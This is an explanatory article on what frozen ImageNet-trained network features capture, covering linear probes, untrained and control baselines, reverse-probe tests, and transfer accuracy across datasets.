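# What frozen ImageNet features capture beyond the classes they were trained on

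## What frozen ImageNet features are and how a task can differ from their training

An image classifier is a neural network that turns the pixels of a photograph into a score for each class on a fixed list. Researchers have trained many such networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To reuse one for another task, they remove the part that produces the class scores, train the rest no further, and keep the numbers it computes for each image, which are called frozen features. People have used these features to tell bird species apart, recognise rooms, and detect whether someone in a picture is wearing a hat. The network was trained only to name objects, so researchers have to test case by case whether its features also capture other properties, such as the number of objects or the direction of a pointing hand.

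### The photographs and their labels

Most of these networks were trained on ImageNet-1k, the part of ImageNet used for a yearly recognition contest. According to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with between 732 and 1,300 images per class. The organisers found candidate images by entering class names into image search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to confirm that each image showed the named object. Each image has exactly one label, and the labels are accurate, with only 5 errors found in a hand check of 1,500 test images. Some classes are very specific, including 120 dog breeds.

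The details that the labels leave out matter more here. The organisers encouraged workers to accept pictures regardless of how many objects they showed, how cluttered they were, or whether something hid part of the object. A picture gets the same label whether it shows one banana or a bunch, and whether the banana is on the left or the right.

ImageNet-1k is a selection from a larger dataset of 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes, called ImageNet-21k or, in some papers, 22k. The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from general to specific. The organisers chose the 1,000 classes so that none contains another, but in the larger dataset one class can contain another. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021) points out that it has both "chair" and "furniture" as classes, and a picture of a chair may carry either label. The paper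 also shows two photographs of cows, one labelled "cow" and the other "animal". A model described as "trained on ImageNet" may have been trained on either dataset.

### From pixels to class scores

ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), is a good example. It takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and passes it through a long series of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. Through the layers, the grid of places gets coarser and the number of filters grows, until the last stage gives a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in every cell. The network averages each of the 2,048 over the 49 cells to produce the feature vector $x$, a single list of 2,048 numbers. This is the output of the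 penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores and the usual source of frozen features.

One more layer turns $x$ into scores, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z = Wx + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $W$ is a table of 1,000 rows with 2,048 weights each. To get the score of class $k$, the network multiplies each feature by the matching weight in row $k$, adds up the products, and adds a constant $b_k$. The softmax converts the scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. The cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, depends only on the probability $p_y$ of the correct class. It is zero when $p_y$ is one, and about 6.9 when all 1,000 classes are given equal probability. Over many passes through the photographs, training adjusts every weight in the network to lower the average loss. This average is the training objective.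 Other objectives exist, and they change the features.

The software library PyTorch distributes pretrained versions of ResNet-50, which has 25,557,032 weights. The documentation page *resnet50* lists two versions with the same architecture. One correctly classifies 76.13% of ImageNet-1k test pictures, and the other, trained with a newer recipe, correctly classifies 80.858%. A claim about "ResNet-50 features" is incomplete unless it specifies the version.

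Removing the last layer takes away $W$ and $b$, about two million weights. The remaining 23.5 million or so still turn any picture into 2,048 numbers, and they are frozen if nobody changes them after that.

### Probes, fine-tuning and training from scratch

The simplest way to use frozen features is to fit a linear probe, a new last layer that predicts a chosen property, called the target property. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). They attached a softmax classifier of the form above to each layer of a network and trained only the classifier, so that probing did not change the features. Their probes predicted the original classes, but they noted that any other set of labels would work. For a quantity such as distance, the probe is a linear regression. The target property is linearly decodable if the probe predicts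 it on images that were not used to fit the probe.

Fine-tuning continues to train some or all of the pretrained weights on the new task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) explain in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that when there are few new images and many weights, fine-tuning may overfit, meaning that the network memorises the examples. People therefore often leave the features frozen in such cases. Training from scratch starts with random weights and uses only the new images.

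Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of largely AI-written lecture notes, compares all three methods on a toy problem. A small network first learned to tell airplanes from automobiles on 600 pictures. The new task was to tell cats from trucks, with 30 training pictures. Training from scratch gave 63.6% accuracy, a linear probe on the frozen network 69.5%, and fine-tuning 76.7%. A linear probe trained on the same 30 pictures, but using a frozen ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50 with 512 features), reached 98.1%. Birchfield rightly notes that ImageNet already contains cats and several types of vehicle.

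All of these ImageNet networks come from supervised pretraining. Pretraining is a network's initial training on a large dataset, before it is used for other tasks, and "supervised" means that people labeled the data.

Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels. In one common form, the network receives two versions of the same photograph, with different crops and colours, and is trained to produce similar features for both. Another form hides part of the picture and trains the network to reconstruct it.

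Image-text pretraining uses captioned pictures, mostly from the web. One network turns each picture into a vector, and a second does the same for each caption. They are trained so that a picture's vector matches its own caption's vector more closely than those of other captions. CLIP and SigLIP are the usual examples.

### The surprise of 2013 and 2014

In 2013 the normal way to recognise a scene or a bird was still to compute features that people had designed by hand, such as counts of edge directions in small patches, and to fit a classifier to them. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, tried something lazier. They took a network of the design that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, froze it, and fitted linear classifiers to its last hidden layers. One of their tests was SUN-397, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene such as abbeys, diners and stadiums. With 50 training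 images per class they reached 40.94% accuracy, against 38.0% for the best earlier method, which combined many hand-designed features. (The paper's text and table disagree on which layer and which classifier gave the 40.94%, but all four combinations in the table beat 38.0%.)

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tested the idea on a series of tasks ordered by distance from ImageNet classification. They used 4,096 features from OverFeat, another network trained on ImageNet, again with a linear classifier. The most striking result was on nine attributes of people, including whether a person wears a hat, jeans or glasses. The frozen features scored 73.0 out of 100 in mean average precision, which measures how well a method ranks pictures with an attribute above those without it. Two specialised methods scored 69.9 and 65.2, even though both had trained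 on annotations of body parts, which the frozen features did not use. But on glasses, which are small, the frozen features scored 42.5 and the better of the two specialised methods scored 55.6.

These results changed how people did computer vision, but they revealed less about the content of the features than the excitement suggested. Traditional hand-designed features were a weak baseline. Donahue and colleagues report in a footnote that the same network with random weights did about as well. The rival methods also lacked the benefit of a million labelled photographs. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared 16 networks on 12 datasets and concluded that ImageNet features are "less general than previously suggested".

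### How a task can differ from the training

Yosinski and colleagues define the generality of features learned on one task as the extent to which they can be used for another. By this definition, generality depends on both tasks, so it cannot be judged from the features alone. It helps to specify how the two tasks differ.

A task's categories may be new. ImageNet-1k has ten classes of car, such as "sports car", while the Stanford Cars dataset has 196, by make, model and year. The task is still to identify the object in an ordinary photograph, but the categories are finer than those used in training. Not every dataset with a different name has new categories. Kornblith and colleagues note that most of the breeds in a popular dataset of cats and dogs correspond directly to ImageNet classes, so a high score there is weak evidence that the features capture anything beyond the training classes.

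A task can use a new kind of image while keeping the same categories. Donahue and colleagues tested frozen features on office objects shown in Amazon product photographs and in webcam pictures. A linear classifier fitted to the product photographs classified 53.9% of the webcam pictures correctly, while one fitted to a small number of webcam pictures classified 78.7% correctly using the same features. The features therefore held enough information to classify many more webcam pictures correctly, and much of the first classifier's error came from applying it to a different kind of picture. Telescope images differ even more from ImageNet photographs. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025) applied ResNet-50 to images from a survey of the Andromeda galaxy.

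A task may also involve predicting something other than a class, such as the number of objects or their position, orientation, distance or colour. This is the largest departure from the training task, because these properties can change while the class label stays the same. A network could name every object perfectly and retain no information about how many there are, though it could also retain a great deal, since nothing in the loss directly penalises extra information.

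A task that looks new can overlap with the classes the network was trained on. Razavian and colleagues included wearing a T-shirt among their nine attributes of a person, but "T-shirt" is also one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A new task can also correlate with a trained class. If bananas mostly come in bunches, a probe for "more than one object" can score well by recognising bananas.

### Present, readable and used

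Saying that the features "capture" depth or pose may mean that the information is present in them, that a linear probe can read it, or that the network uses it to classify objects. These claims need different evidence, but papers often conflate them.

Saying that features contain information about a property means only that the features differ in some way when the property differs. No layer can add information about the picture that the layer before it lacked, so by this standard no layer's features can be better than the raw pixels. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw code. The printout holds more information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the danger in time to escape.

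A linear probe can read a property only if the features encode it linearly. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 with equal odds, and the property is whether they agree. Together the features fully determine the property, yet a linear regression on them explains none of its variance (R² = 0). A failed linear probe is therefore poor evidence that the features lack a property, though *Probing Classifiers* (2021) observes that people often interpret it that way.

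Deep networks generally lose information about their input while making what remains easier to read out. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50 for the ImageNet classes, the error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. Part of that fall may come from their method, since they averaged each layer over its grid before probing it, which gave the probe 256 numbers at the first block and 2,048 at the last.

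High probe scores also need careful interpretation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026), which deals with language models, warns that a high score shows that information is available, but not how much it shapes the features. It also warns that the probe may be using something that is only correlated with the target.

A probe cannot show that a network uses a piece of information to produce its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple example. Suppose the network's last hidden state holds a label that is 0 or 1, and its two class scores are 0 and the label minus 2. The second score is then −2 or −1, so the network always picks the first class. A probe can read the label from the hidden state without error, even though the label never changes which class the network picks. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites work on real language models in which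 probes recovered the correct answer from inside models that had just given a wrong one. A layer may also carry what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers never use.

ResNet-50's features have room for information that doesn't affect its class scores. The table $W$ has 1,000 rows and $x$ has 2,048 dimensions, so $x$ can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any class score. A property that varied only along these directions could be perfectly readable from $x$ without affecting the predicted class. Experiments are needed to find out whether training encodes anything along those directions. ResNet-18 has only 512 features for the same 1,000 classes, so its last layer may have no such directions.

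To show that a model uses a property, one has to change the property and see whether the output changes. Birchfield tested this with two small classifiers for cats and automobiles. One was trained on pictures with a five-by-five-pixel white square in the top left corner of every automobile. It got 98.0% right on test pictures with the square and 63.0% on pictures without it. The other was trained without the square and got 83.5% right with it and 86.5% without it. A probe might well have found the square in the features of both classifiers.

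## Testing whether a property can be read from a frozen network

Most claims about what frozen features capture rest on a linear probe. A probe takes minutes to fit, and a high score is easy to get, but interpreting the score requires comparisons. Choosing these is harder, and a different choice can reverse the conclusion.

### Fitting the probe

The first step is to define the target property precisely enough that two people would label the same picture the same way. "Number of objects" is too vague, because labelers could disagree about whether to count a half-hidden banana or the table under it. The definition also determines the type of probe, which is logistic regression for a category and ridge regression for a quantity.

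Next, the experimenter divides the images into a training set for fitting the probe, a validation set for choosing its settings and a test set for the final score. No person, object or scene should appear in more than one set. Shkolnikov (2026) probed for the direction a head faces, using 15,678 images of 20 people. With a random split, nearly every person in the test set would also be in the training set, and the probe could score well by recognising people and predicting each one's usual pose. Shkolnikov therefore trained on 16 people and tested on the other 4. Four people are still a small sample, however many images there are of each. Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, split their tissue images by patient for the same reason.

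The experimenter then runs every image through the network once and stores the features. Kornblith and colleagues used the whole image, without the random crops that are common in training. Some researchers also standardise the features by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training set. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) points out that standardising cannot change whether a linear classifier can separate two classes. It does change the fitted probe when the weights are penalised, as they nearly always are.

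For a quantity $y$, ridge regression finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - w\cdot x_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ holds the features of image $i$ and $n$ is the number of training images. For a category, logistic regression minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

where $p_{y_i}$ is the softmax probability of the correct category and $W$ has one row of weights per category. The second term in each formula is the L2 penalty. It keeps the weights small, which matters because a probe with 2,048 weights and only 1,000 training images can usually fit any labels at all, including random ones. The score for ridge regression is R² on the test images:

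$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the mean label. A probe that does worse than guessing the mean gets a negative R².

The penalty shrinks a feature's weight more when the feature varies less. With a single feature of variance $s^2$, ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised weight by $ns^2/(ns^2+\lambda)$, which is close to 1 when $s^2$ is much larger than $\lambda/n$ and close to 0 when it is much smaller. The same $\lambda$ can therefore barely change the weights for one network and shrink them almost to zero for another.

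The best $\lambda$ isn't known in advance, so researchers try a range of values on the validation set. Kornblith and colleagues tried 45 logarithmically spaced values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{5}$, and *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) used the same grid. The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), tried 96. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) tried only three, which is risky if the networks differ in scale. All four then refitted the probe on the training and validation images together. A value of $\lambda$ from one paper may not suit another, since some researchers sum the losses over all images and others average them.

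Choosing settings on the test set inflates the score. Shkolnikov, who also probed for the joint angles of fingers, admits to having done this. To measure the inflation, Shkolnikov repeated the analysis with nested cross-validation, in which the images used for scoring play no part in choosing the settings. R² fell from 0.523 to 0.494 for DINOv2, a self-supervised network, but changed by at most 0.006 for five other networks.

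The last step is to put an error bar on the result. With given data and a given $\lambda$, ridge and logistic regression have one best solution, so refitting the same probe gives the same result. The error bar therefore has to come from variation across splits, test images or networks. *Probing Visual Concepts*, whose probes involve some randomness in training, reports the mean and standard deviation over ten runs. To compare two networks on one test set, Kornblith and colleagues randomly swapped the networks' predictions image by image and counted how often the resulting difference in accuracy was at least as large as the original one. They note that this compares two trained networks, not two architectures, because retraining either one from different random weights would give different features.

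### Controls and the mistakes they catch

*Probing Classifiers* gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the comparison. The simplest comparison is chance, meaning the best score possible without looking at the picture. If 85% of the pictures show a single object, always answering "one" is 85% accurate. For R², chance is 0.

A second comparison fits the same probe to raw pixels, usually of a shrunken image. If it succeeds, the property was linearly readable before the network processed the image. Svatko and colleagues, who predicted the activity of 50 genes from pictures of tissue, used an even cruder version with only the mean, spread and skewness of each colour channel. They also tested the number of cells as a suspected shortcut. On one set of prostate samples, predictions from cell number alone had an average correlation of 0.37 with the truth,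 compared with 0.41 for the best network trained on other kinds of images. *Excess Separability* (2026), which is about language models, goes further and requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences.

The untrained baseline applies the same probe to the same architecture with random weights. It shows how much of a result comes from the architecture rather than from training. An untrained network still combines neighbouring pixels and preserves a rough layout of the picture, which is sometimes enough. Svatko and colleagues tested how well features of cell images group genes with related functions. Untrained networks did about as well as pretrained ones of the same type, and a single layer of random filters was also competitive. On ImageNet-1k classes, the untrained networks failed. (Both tests compared features directly, without a linear probe.)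 Because the baseline's performance varies so much between tasks, it has to be run on the task in question.

One untrained network is a single random draw, so it is better to use several. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found emotional responses in a dead fish, turns this into a significance test. With $B$ untrained networks,

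$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of untrained networks that score at least as high}}{B+1}$$

With 20 untrained networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one experiment, probes used the features of BERT, a language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 untrained copies. The trained features contain the information, but much of it was already available in the input, and only the difference from the untrained copies can count as learned.

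Another possible mistake is to credit the features with something that the probe has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed it for probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 categories and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task:

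| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the larger one could have got its score almost entirely by memorising.

For photographs, random control labels can be assigned by object class instead of by word. To test a probe for the number of objects, the experimenter gives each class a random number, such as 3 for all banana pictures and 1 for all chair pictures, and trains the probe on these labels. Its score on new pictures of the same classes shows how well a probe can do by recognising the class and recalling its label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, adds a stricter control that shuffles the real labels within each group. With photographs,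 shuffling the counts within each class would preserve the class's usual counts and remove only the link between a picture and its own count. The drop in score from real to shuffled labels would then measure what the probe reads beyond the class.

For quantities, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles all the labels ten times and reports the share of the error that the real probe removes, which is 1 − (real error / average error with shuffled labels). A probe trained on fully shuffled labels should do no better than chance on new images. If it does better, information has leaked between the training and test sets.

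*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best possible solution to one is pure memorisation, which makes it quite unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the features came from an untrained model, so this accuracy depends on the features as well as on the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the model "genuinely encodes" the property. High selectivity makes memorisation a less likely explanation, but it cannot replace a comparison with an untrained model.

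The other defence against memorisation is to limit the probe's capacity. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a large probe may learn the task by itself and needs more labels. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy barely changed (97.2) and selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular remedy at the time but did not reliably help. Linear probes were the most selective without such tuning, which is a good reason to start with one.

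### Why random features can pass the test

Even a linear probe with a perfect score is weak evidence that a network has learned the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, base this claim on an older result about random features. Suppose that each feature is a randomly drawn function $\psi_\omega(x)$ of the image, where $\omega$ stands for the random draw. If a property $z$ varies smoothly enough with the image, one can write it as a weighted average over all possible draws:

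$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\right]$$

A network with $d$ random features provides a sample of $d$ such functions. A linear probe that gives the $i$-th one the weight $\beta(\omega_i)/d$ computes the sample average, which gets closer to $z$ as the sample grows. For $k$ properties, the expected squared error is at most

$$\frac{k\,K^2 M^2}{d}$$

where $K$ is the largest size a feature can have and $M$ limits the size of the weights $\beta$. Doubling the number of features halves this bound, and training plays no part in it.

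The argument shows that good weights exist, but not how many labelled images are needed to find them. $M$ may also be enormous for a complicated property, so the result does not settle whether the 768 or 2,048 features of a real network are enough. Kutluozen and colleagues first tried a toy case. They drew two hidden coordinates at random, computed 256 wavy functions of them, and passed these through a small network with random weights. With about 100 features, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network.

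### A worked example

To test real networks, Kutluozen and colleagues used 20,000 computer-generated scenes, half set under water and half in the Wild West. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the target properties are the horizontal position and depth of all six, 12 numbers in total. The main network, DINOv3-B/16, is a self-supervised vision transformer that produces 768 features. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them.

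With a fixed penalty of $\lambda = 1$, the average R² for the 12 positions is 0.88. Many researchers would conclude from this result alone that the network has learned to represent position.

With the same penalty, the untrained baseline scores 0.33 overall, 0.41 on the people and 0.17 on the small animals. The architecture therefore provides some information about position, but training seems to account for most of the score.

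However, the fixed penalty was unfair. The untrained features have 14 to 29 times less total variance than the pretrained ones, so the same $\lambda$ shrinks their weights far more. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation for each network, the untrained baseline doubled from 0.33 to 0.66, while the pretrained network rose only to 0.91. The advantage of training fell from 0.55 to 0.25. (The paper's main text puts the 0.66 next to the 0.41, but the first covers all 12 positions and the second only the people.)

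The gap on the animals remains after tuning, so training mainly adds information about the position of small things. Results on an earlier set of drawings, each showing one smiley face, support this. The untrained network matched the pretrained one on the position, size and skin colour of the face, with R² above 0.85. On the eyes and mouth, the untrained network reached at most 0.23, compared with 0.67 to 0.99 for the pretrained network.

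A linear probe on the raw pixels of the scenes, shrunk to 32 by 32, scores 0.995, higher than a probe on any of the networks. Each person and animal in these drawings moves only within its own lane, so a few pixels are enough to locate it. Position was therefore already easy to read from the input, and training seems to have helped DINOv3 keep it readable through the layers, whereas random weights partly scrambled it.

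For ResNet-50, the same test shows no benefit from training, with 0.93 for the pretrained network and 0.95 for the untrained one. However, ResNet-50 rescales its features with averages collected during training, which an untrained copy lacks, and Kutluozen and colleagues leave this network out of their overall counts. Still, the 0.93 alone is not evidence that ImageNet training teaches the network about position in these scenes.

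### Three further tests

A probe's score depends on whether a property can be read from the features. Kutluozen and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the features the property accounts for. They call a network a linear world model of some properties if its features are a linear function of those properties, apart from a small remainder. At the other extreme, the properties can be read but account for only a tiny part of a large set of features. A probe can score equally well in both cases, so they propose three tests to distinguish them.

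The first runs the probe backwards and predicts the features $f$ from the properties $z$:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert f - Wz - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert f - \mathbb{E}f\rVert^2}$$

Suppose 12 of 768 features are exactly the 12 positions, and the other 756 are unrelated to them but vary just as much. The ordinary probe gets a perfect score of 1, while the reverse score is 12/768, or about 0.016. Twelve properties can never explain more variance than the 12 leading principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. The reverse score therefore can't exceed those components' share of the total variance, and Kutluozen and colleagues report the score as a fraction of that limit.

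The second test measures where the property lies in the feature spectrum, the list of the features' principal components ordered by variance. It takes as many leading components as there are properties, rescales them to equal variance, and measures how much of their variance a linear function of the properties explains.

The third test fits a probe on scenes in one visual style and applies it to scenes in the other. Because the scale of the features differs between styles, the score is the correlation between predicted and true positions. The first test worked well in the toy case, where it distinguished three networks that all had a perfect ordinary R². The reverse score was 0.99 for the network trained with a penalty on the weights, 0.78 for the one trained without it, and about 0.2 for the untrained one.

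On the drawn scenes, the results were as follows, with the score of the pretrained network first and that of the untrained one second:

| Network | Training | Ordinary R² | Reverse score, share of ceiling | Leading components | Transfer to other style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16 | self-supervised | 0.91 vs 0.66 | 0.31 vs 0.04 | 0.26 vs 0.03 | 0.46 vs 0.10 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | self-supervised | 0.91 vs 0.58 | 0.35 vs 0.05 | 0.26 vs 0.04 | 0.34 vs 0.07 |
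| DeiT-B/16 | supervised | 0.89 vs 0.55 | 0.27 vs 0.04 | 0.23 vs 0.02 | 0.26 vs 0.02 |
| CLIP-B/16 | image-text | 0.87 vs 0.45 | 0.27 vs 0.04 | 0.21 vs 0.02 | 0.34 vs 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | supervised | 0.93 vs 0.95 | 0.55 vs 0.49 | 0.40 vs 0.35 | 0.27 vs 0.46 |

In all four transformers, position accounts for a much larger share of the feature variance after training, and it is more concentrated in the leading components. In DINOv3, 17 components contain 90% of the variance that the positions can predict, compared with 55 to 59 in its untrained copies. None of the networks is close to a linear world model, but it would be odd if a general-purpose network devoted most of its features to the positions of six figures. Position can be decoded better from the largest DINOv3 model than from the smallest (0.91 against 0.86), even though it accounts for a smaller share of the largest model's variance.

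The transfer results are less uniform. CLIP's trained features transfer hardly better than its untrained ones, and ResNet-50's trained features transfer worse than its untrained ones. DINOv3's trained features transfer clearly better, but a probe trained on one style still can't be used on the other without adjustment. After Kutluozen and colleagues rescaled the DINOv3 probe's predictions using labels from the new style, R² was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other.

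The pattern was similar in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. DINOv3 and CLIP reached 0.28 to 0.36 of the ceiling, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for untrained copies. The ordinary R² was 0.39 for DINOv3 and 0.07 for its untrained copies, but this comparison again uses a fixed penalty, which may exaggerate the gap.

On simpler pictures, the reverse test can be misleading. In 3D Shapes, a set of renderings of a single object in a plain room, DINOv3 and its untrained copies have the same ordinary R² of 0.96, but the untrained copies score much higher on the reverse test (0.67 against 0.11). The properties of one large object and its surroundings account for most of the variation in the pixels, and raw pixels score 0.84 on the reverse test. An untrained network can therefore score well if its features stay close to its input. Two of the six comparisons on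 such datasets also changed sign when the researchers encoded the same properties differently. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat a low reverse score as evidence against a linear world model, but do not treat a high one as proof.

How much these tests matter depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to read positions from more pictures of the same kind needs a good test score, whatever its source. Claiming that a network learned position requires the untrained and raw-pixel baselines. Claiming that position is one of the main ways the features vary also requires the first two tests. The transfer test is the most useful of the three in practice, because people often apply a probe to pictures that differ from those it was fitted on.

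### Reading a failed probe

A low score has more possible explanations than a high one, and the absence of the property is only one of them.

A linear probe may fail because the network stores the property nonlinearly, or because the experimenter defined the property in a way that no linear probe can follow. Hue, for example, runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red, so 0 and 1 are the same colour. When Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3 for hue, the predictions deviated from the true values at both ends of the scale. The usual solution is to predict the sine and cosine of the angle instead. Drawings with two faces are harder. The "first" face is whichever is further left, so all the labels swap when the faces switch order. R² on these drawings stayed below about 0.45 for every property, even for the pretrained network.

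When a linear probe scores poorly, a small nonlinear probe can help check whether the restriction to linear probes is the reason. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran one on sequence models trained on toy tasks. In one case, the linear probe scored only 0.560 and a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525, so the restriction was not the problem. If the nonlinear probe does succeed, it needs its own untrained baseline and control task, because it can memorise more than a linear probe.

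Averaging the features over the whole image can also remove information. Shkolnikov's linear probe on averaged DINOv2 features could hardly predict the sideways tilt of a head (R² = 0.052), while a probe that learned how much weight to give each part of the image reached 0.779. Part of the improvement may come from the second probe's larger size and from using the test score to decide when to stop training it, but the difference is large enough that the network is very unlikely to have discarded the tilt.

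Sometimes R² is low because the property hardly varies. The best of 14 networks at predicting the bend of the thumb got an R² of only 0.195, but 0.701 for the ring finger. Thumb bend had a standard deviation of only 4.9 degrees in the dataset, compared with 13 to 16 for the other fingers. These figures imply a typical error of about 4.4 degrees for the thumb and 7 to 9 degrees for the ring finger. The thumb predictions were closer to the truth, but got the lower R² because guessing the mean was already nearly as accurate. The error in the original units is therefore worth reporting too.

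The probe may also have failed because it had too few labels, or inaccurate ones. To check whether it had too few, one can fit it on a quarter, a half and all of the training images. If the score is still rising when all the images are used, the failure is little evidence about the features. To check whether the labels are inaccurate, one can train a dedicated model on the same images with nothing frozen, a comparison that *Probing Classifiers* calls a skyline. If that model also fails, the problem probably lies in the images or the labels.

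Ruling out these explanations strengthens the case that the property is absent, particularly if a probe succeeds on the raw pixels or an untrained copy of the network but fails on the trained one. A mild version of this occurred with ResNet-50 on 3D Shapes, where a linear probe reached an R² of 0.998 on raw pixels, 0.99 on the untrained network and 0.88 on the pretrained one. Training had made the scene's properties somewhat harder to read with a linear probe, although a nonlinear probe might still recover what the linear one missed.

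## Recognising categories outside the training classes

Recognising new categories is the task closest to ImageNet training, since only the set of classes changes. A linear probe for bird species does the same kind of job as the class layer it replaces, so a network with higher ImageNet accuracy should also classify birds more accurately. This pattern holds for ordinary web photographs when the networks were trained with the same recipe, but it mostly fails for images from clinics, satellites and camera traps.

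### Sixteen networks on twelve datasets

Kornblith and colleagues ran the best-known test of this expectation, using 16 convolutional networks and 12 datasets. The networks' ImageNet-1k accuracy ranged from 71.6% for a small MobileNet to 80.8% for a large NASNet. The datasets had between 2,040 and 75,750 training images and covered everyday objects, scenes and textures, as well as types of food, bird, car, aircraft, pet and flower. For each network and dataset, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the frozen penultimate-layer features. They also fine-tuned every network and trained every architecture from scratch.

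To average over datasets, they converted each accuracy $p$ into log odds:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Log odds are useful for comparing accuracy gains across datasets because a one-point gain removes a larger share of the errors at 95% than at 60%. When Inception-ResNet v2 replaces MobileNet v2, the accuracy of classifiers trained on frozen features rises from 68.4% to 78.6% on Food-101 and from 91.7% to 94.9% on flowers. The Food-101 gain is about three times as large in percentage points, but both gains are about 0.5 in log odds, because each multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by about 1.7.

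ImageNet accuracy and average transfer accuracy, both in log odds, correlated at r = 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 after fine-tuning, but at only 0.55 for training from scratch.

These figures come from networks that Kornblith and colleagues trained with identical settings. With publicly available versions, the correlation for frozen features dropped to 0.37 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Those versions differed in regularisers such as label smoothing and dropout, which changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but could lower transfer accuracy by about as much as the gap between the best and worst of the 16 retrained networks. Most people choose among publicly available networks, so the 0.37 is more relevant to them than the much-quoted 0.99.

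The 0.99 correlation applies only to the average over 12 datasets. Inception v3 and ResNet-101 both reached 78.6% on ImageNet when retrained, yet the accuracy of their frozen features differed by up to about five points on individual datasets. Inception v3 was better on car models (65.3% against 60.1%), and ResNet-101 was better on CIFAR-100, which contains tiny pictures of everyday objects (78.9% against 76.2%). Inception v3 uses input images of 299 by 299 pixels, while ResNet-101 uses 224 by 224. The higher resolution may help with the details of a car.

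Some pictures that were supposed to be new to the network were already in ImageNet. Kornblith and colleagues found that up to 6.2% of the training images in the pets dataset were duplicates of ImageNet images. They had set their detector to report too many matches rather than too few. On CIFAR-100, a fine-tuned NASNet classified 95.6% of the duplicated test pictures correctly and 87.5% of the others. The duplicates raised the overall score by only 0.2 points because they made up 2.3% of the test pictures.

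### Distance from the training classes

The 12 datasets differ in many ways at once, so results on them cannot separate the effect of new categories from that of the other differences. *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) introduces a benchmark, ImageNet-CoG, to isolate this effect. All its images come from ImageNet-21k, so the image source and labelling method stay the same and only the categories change.

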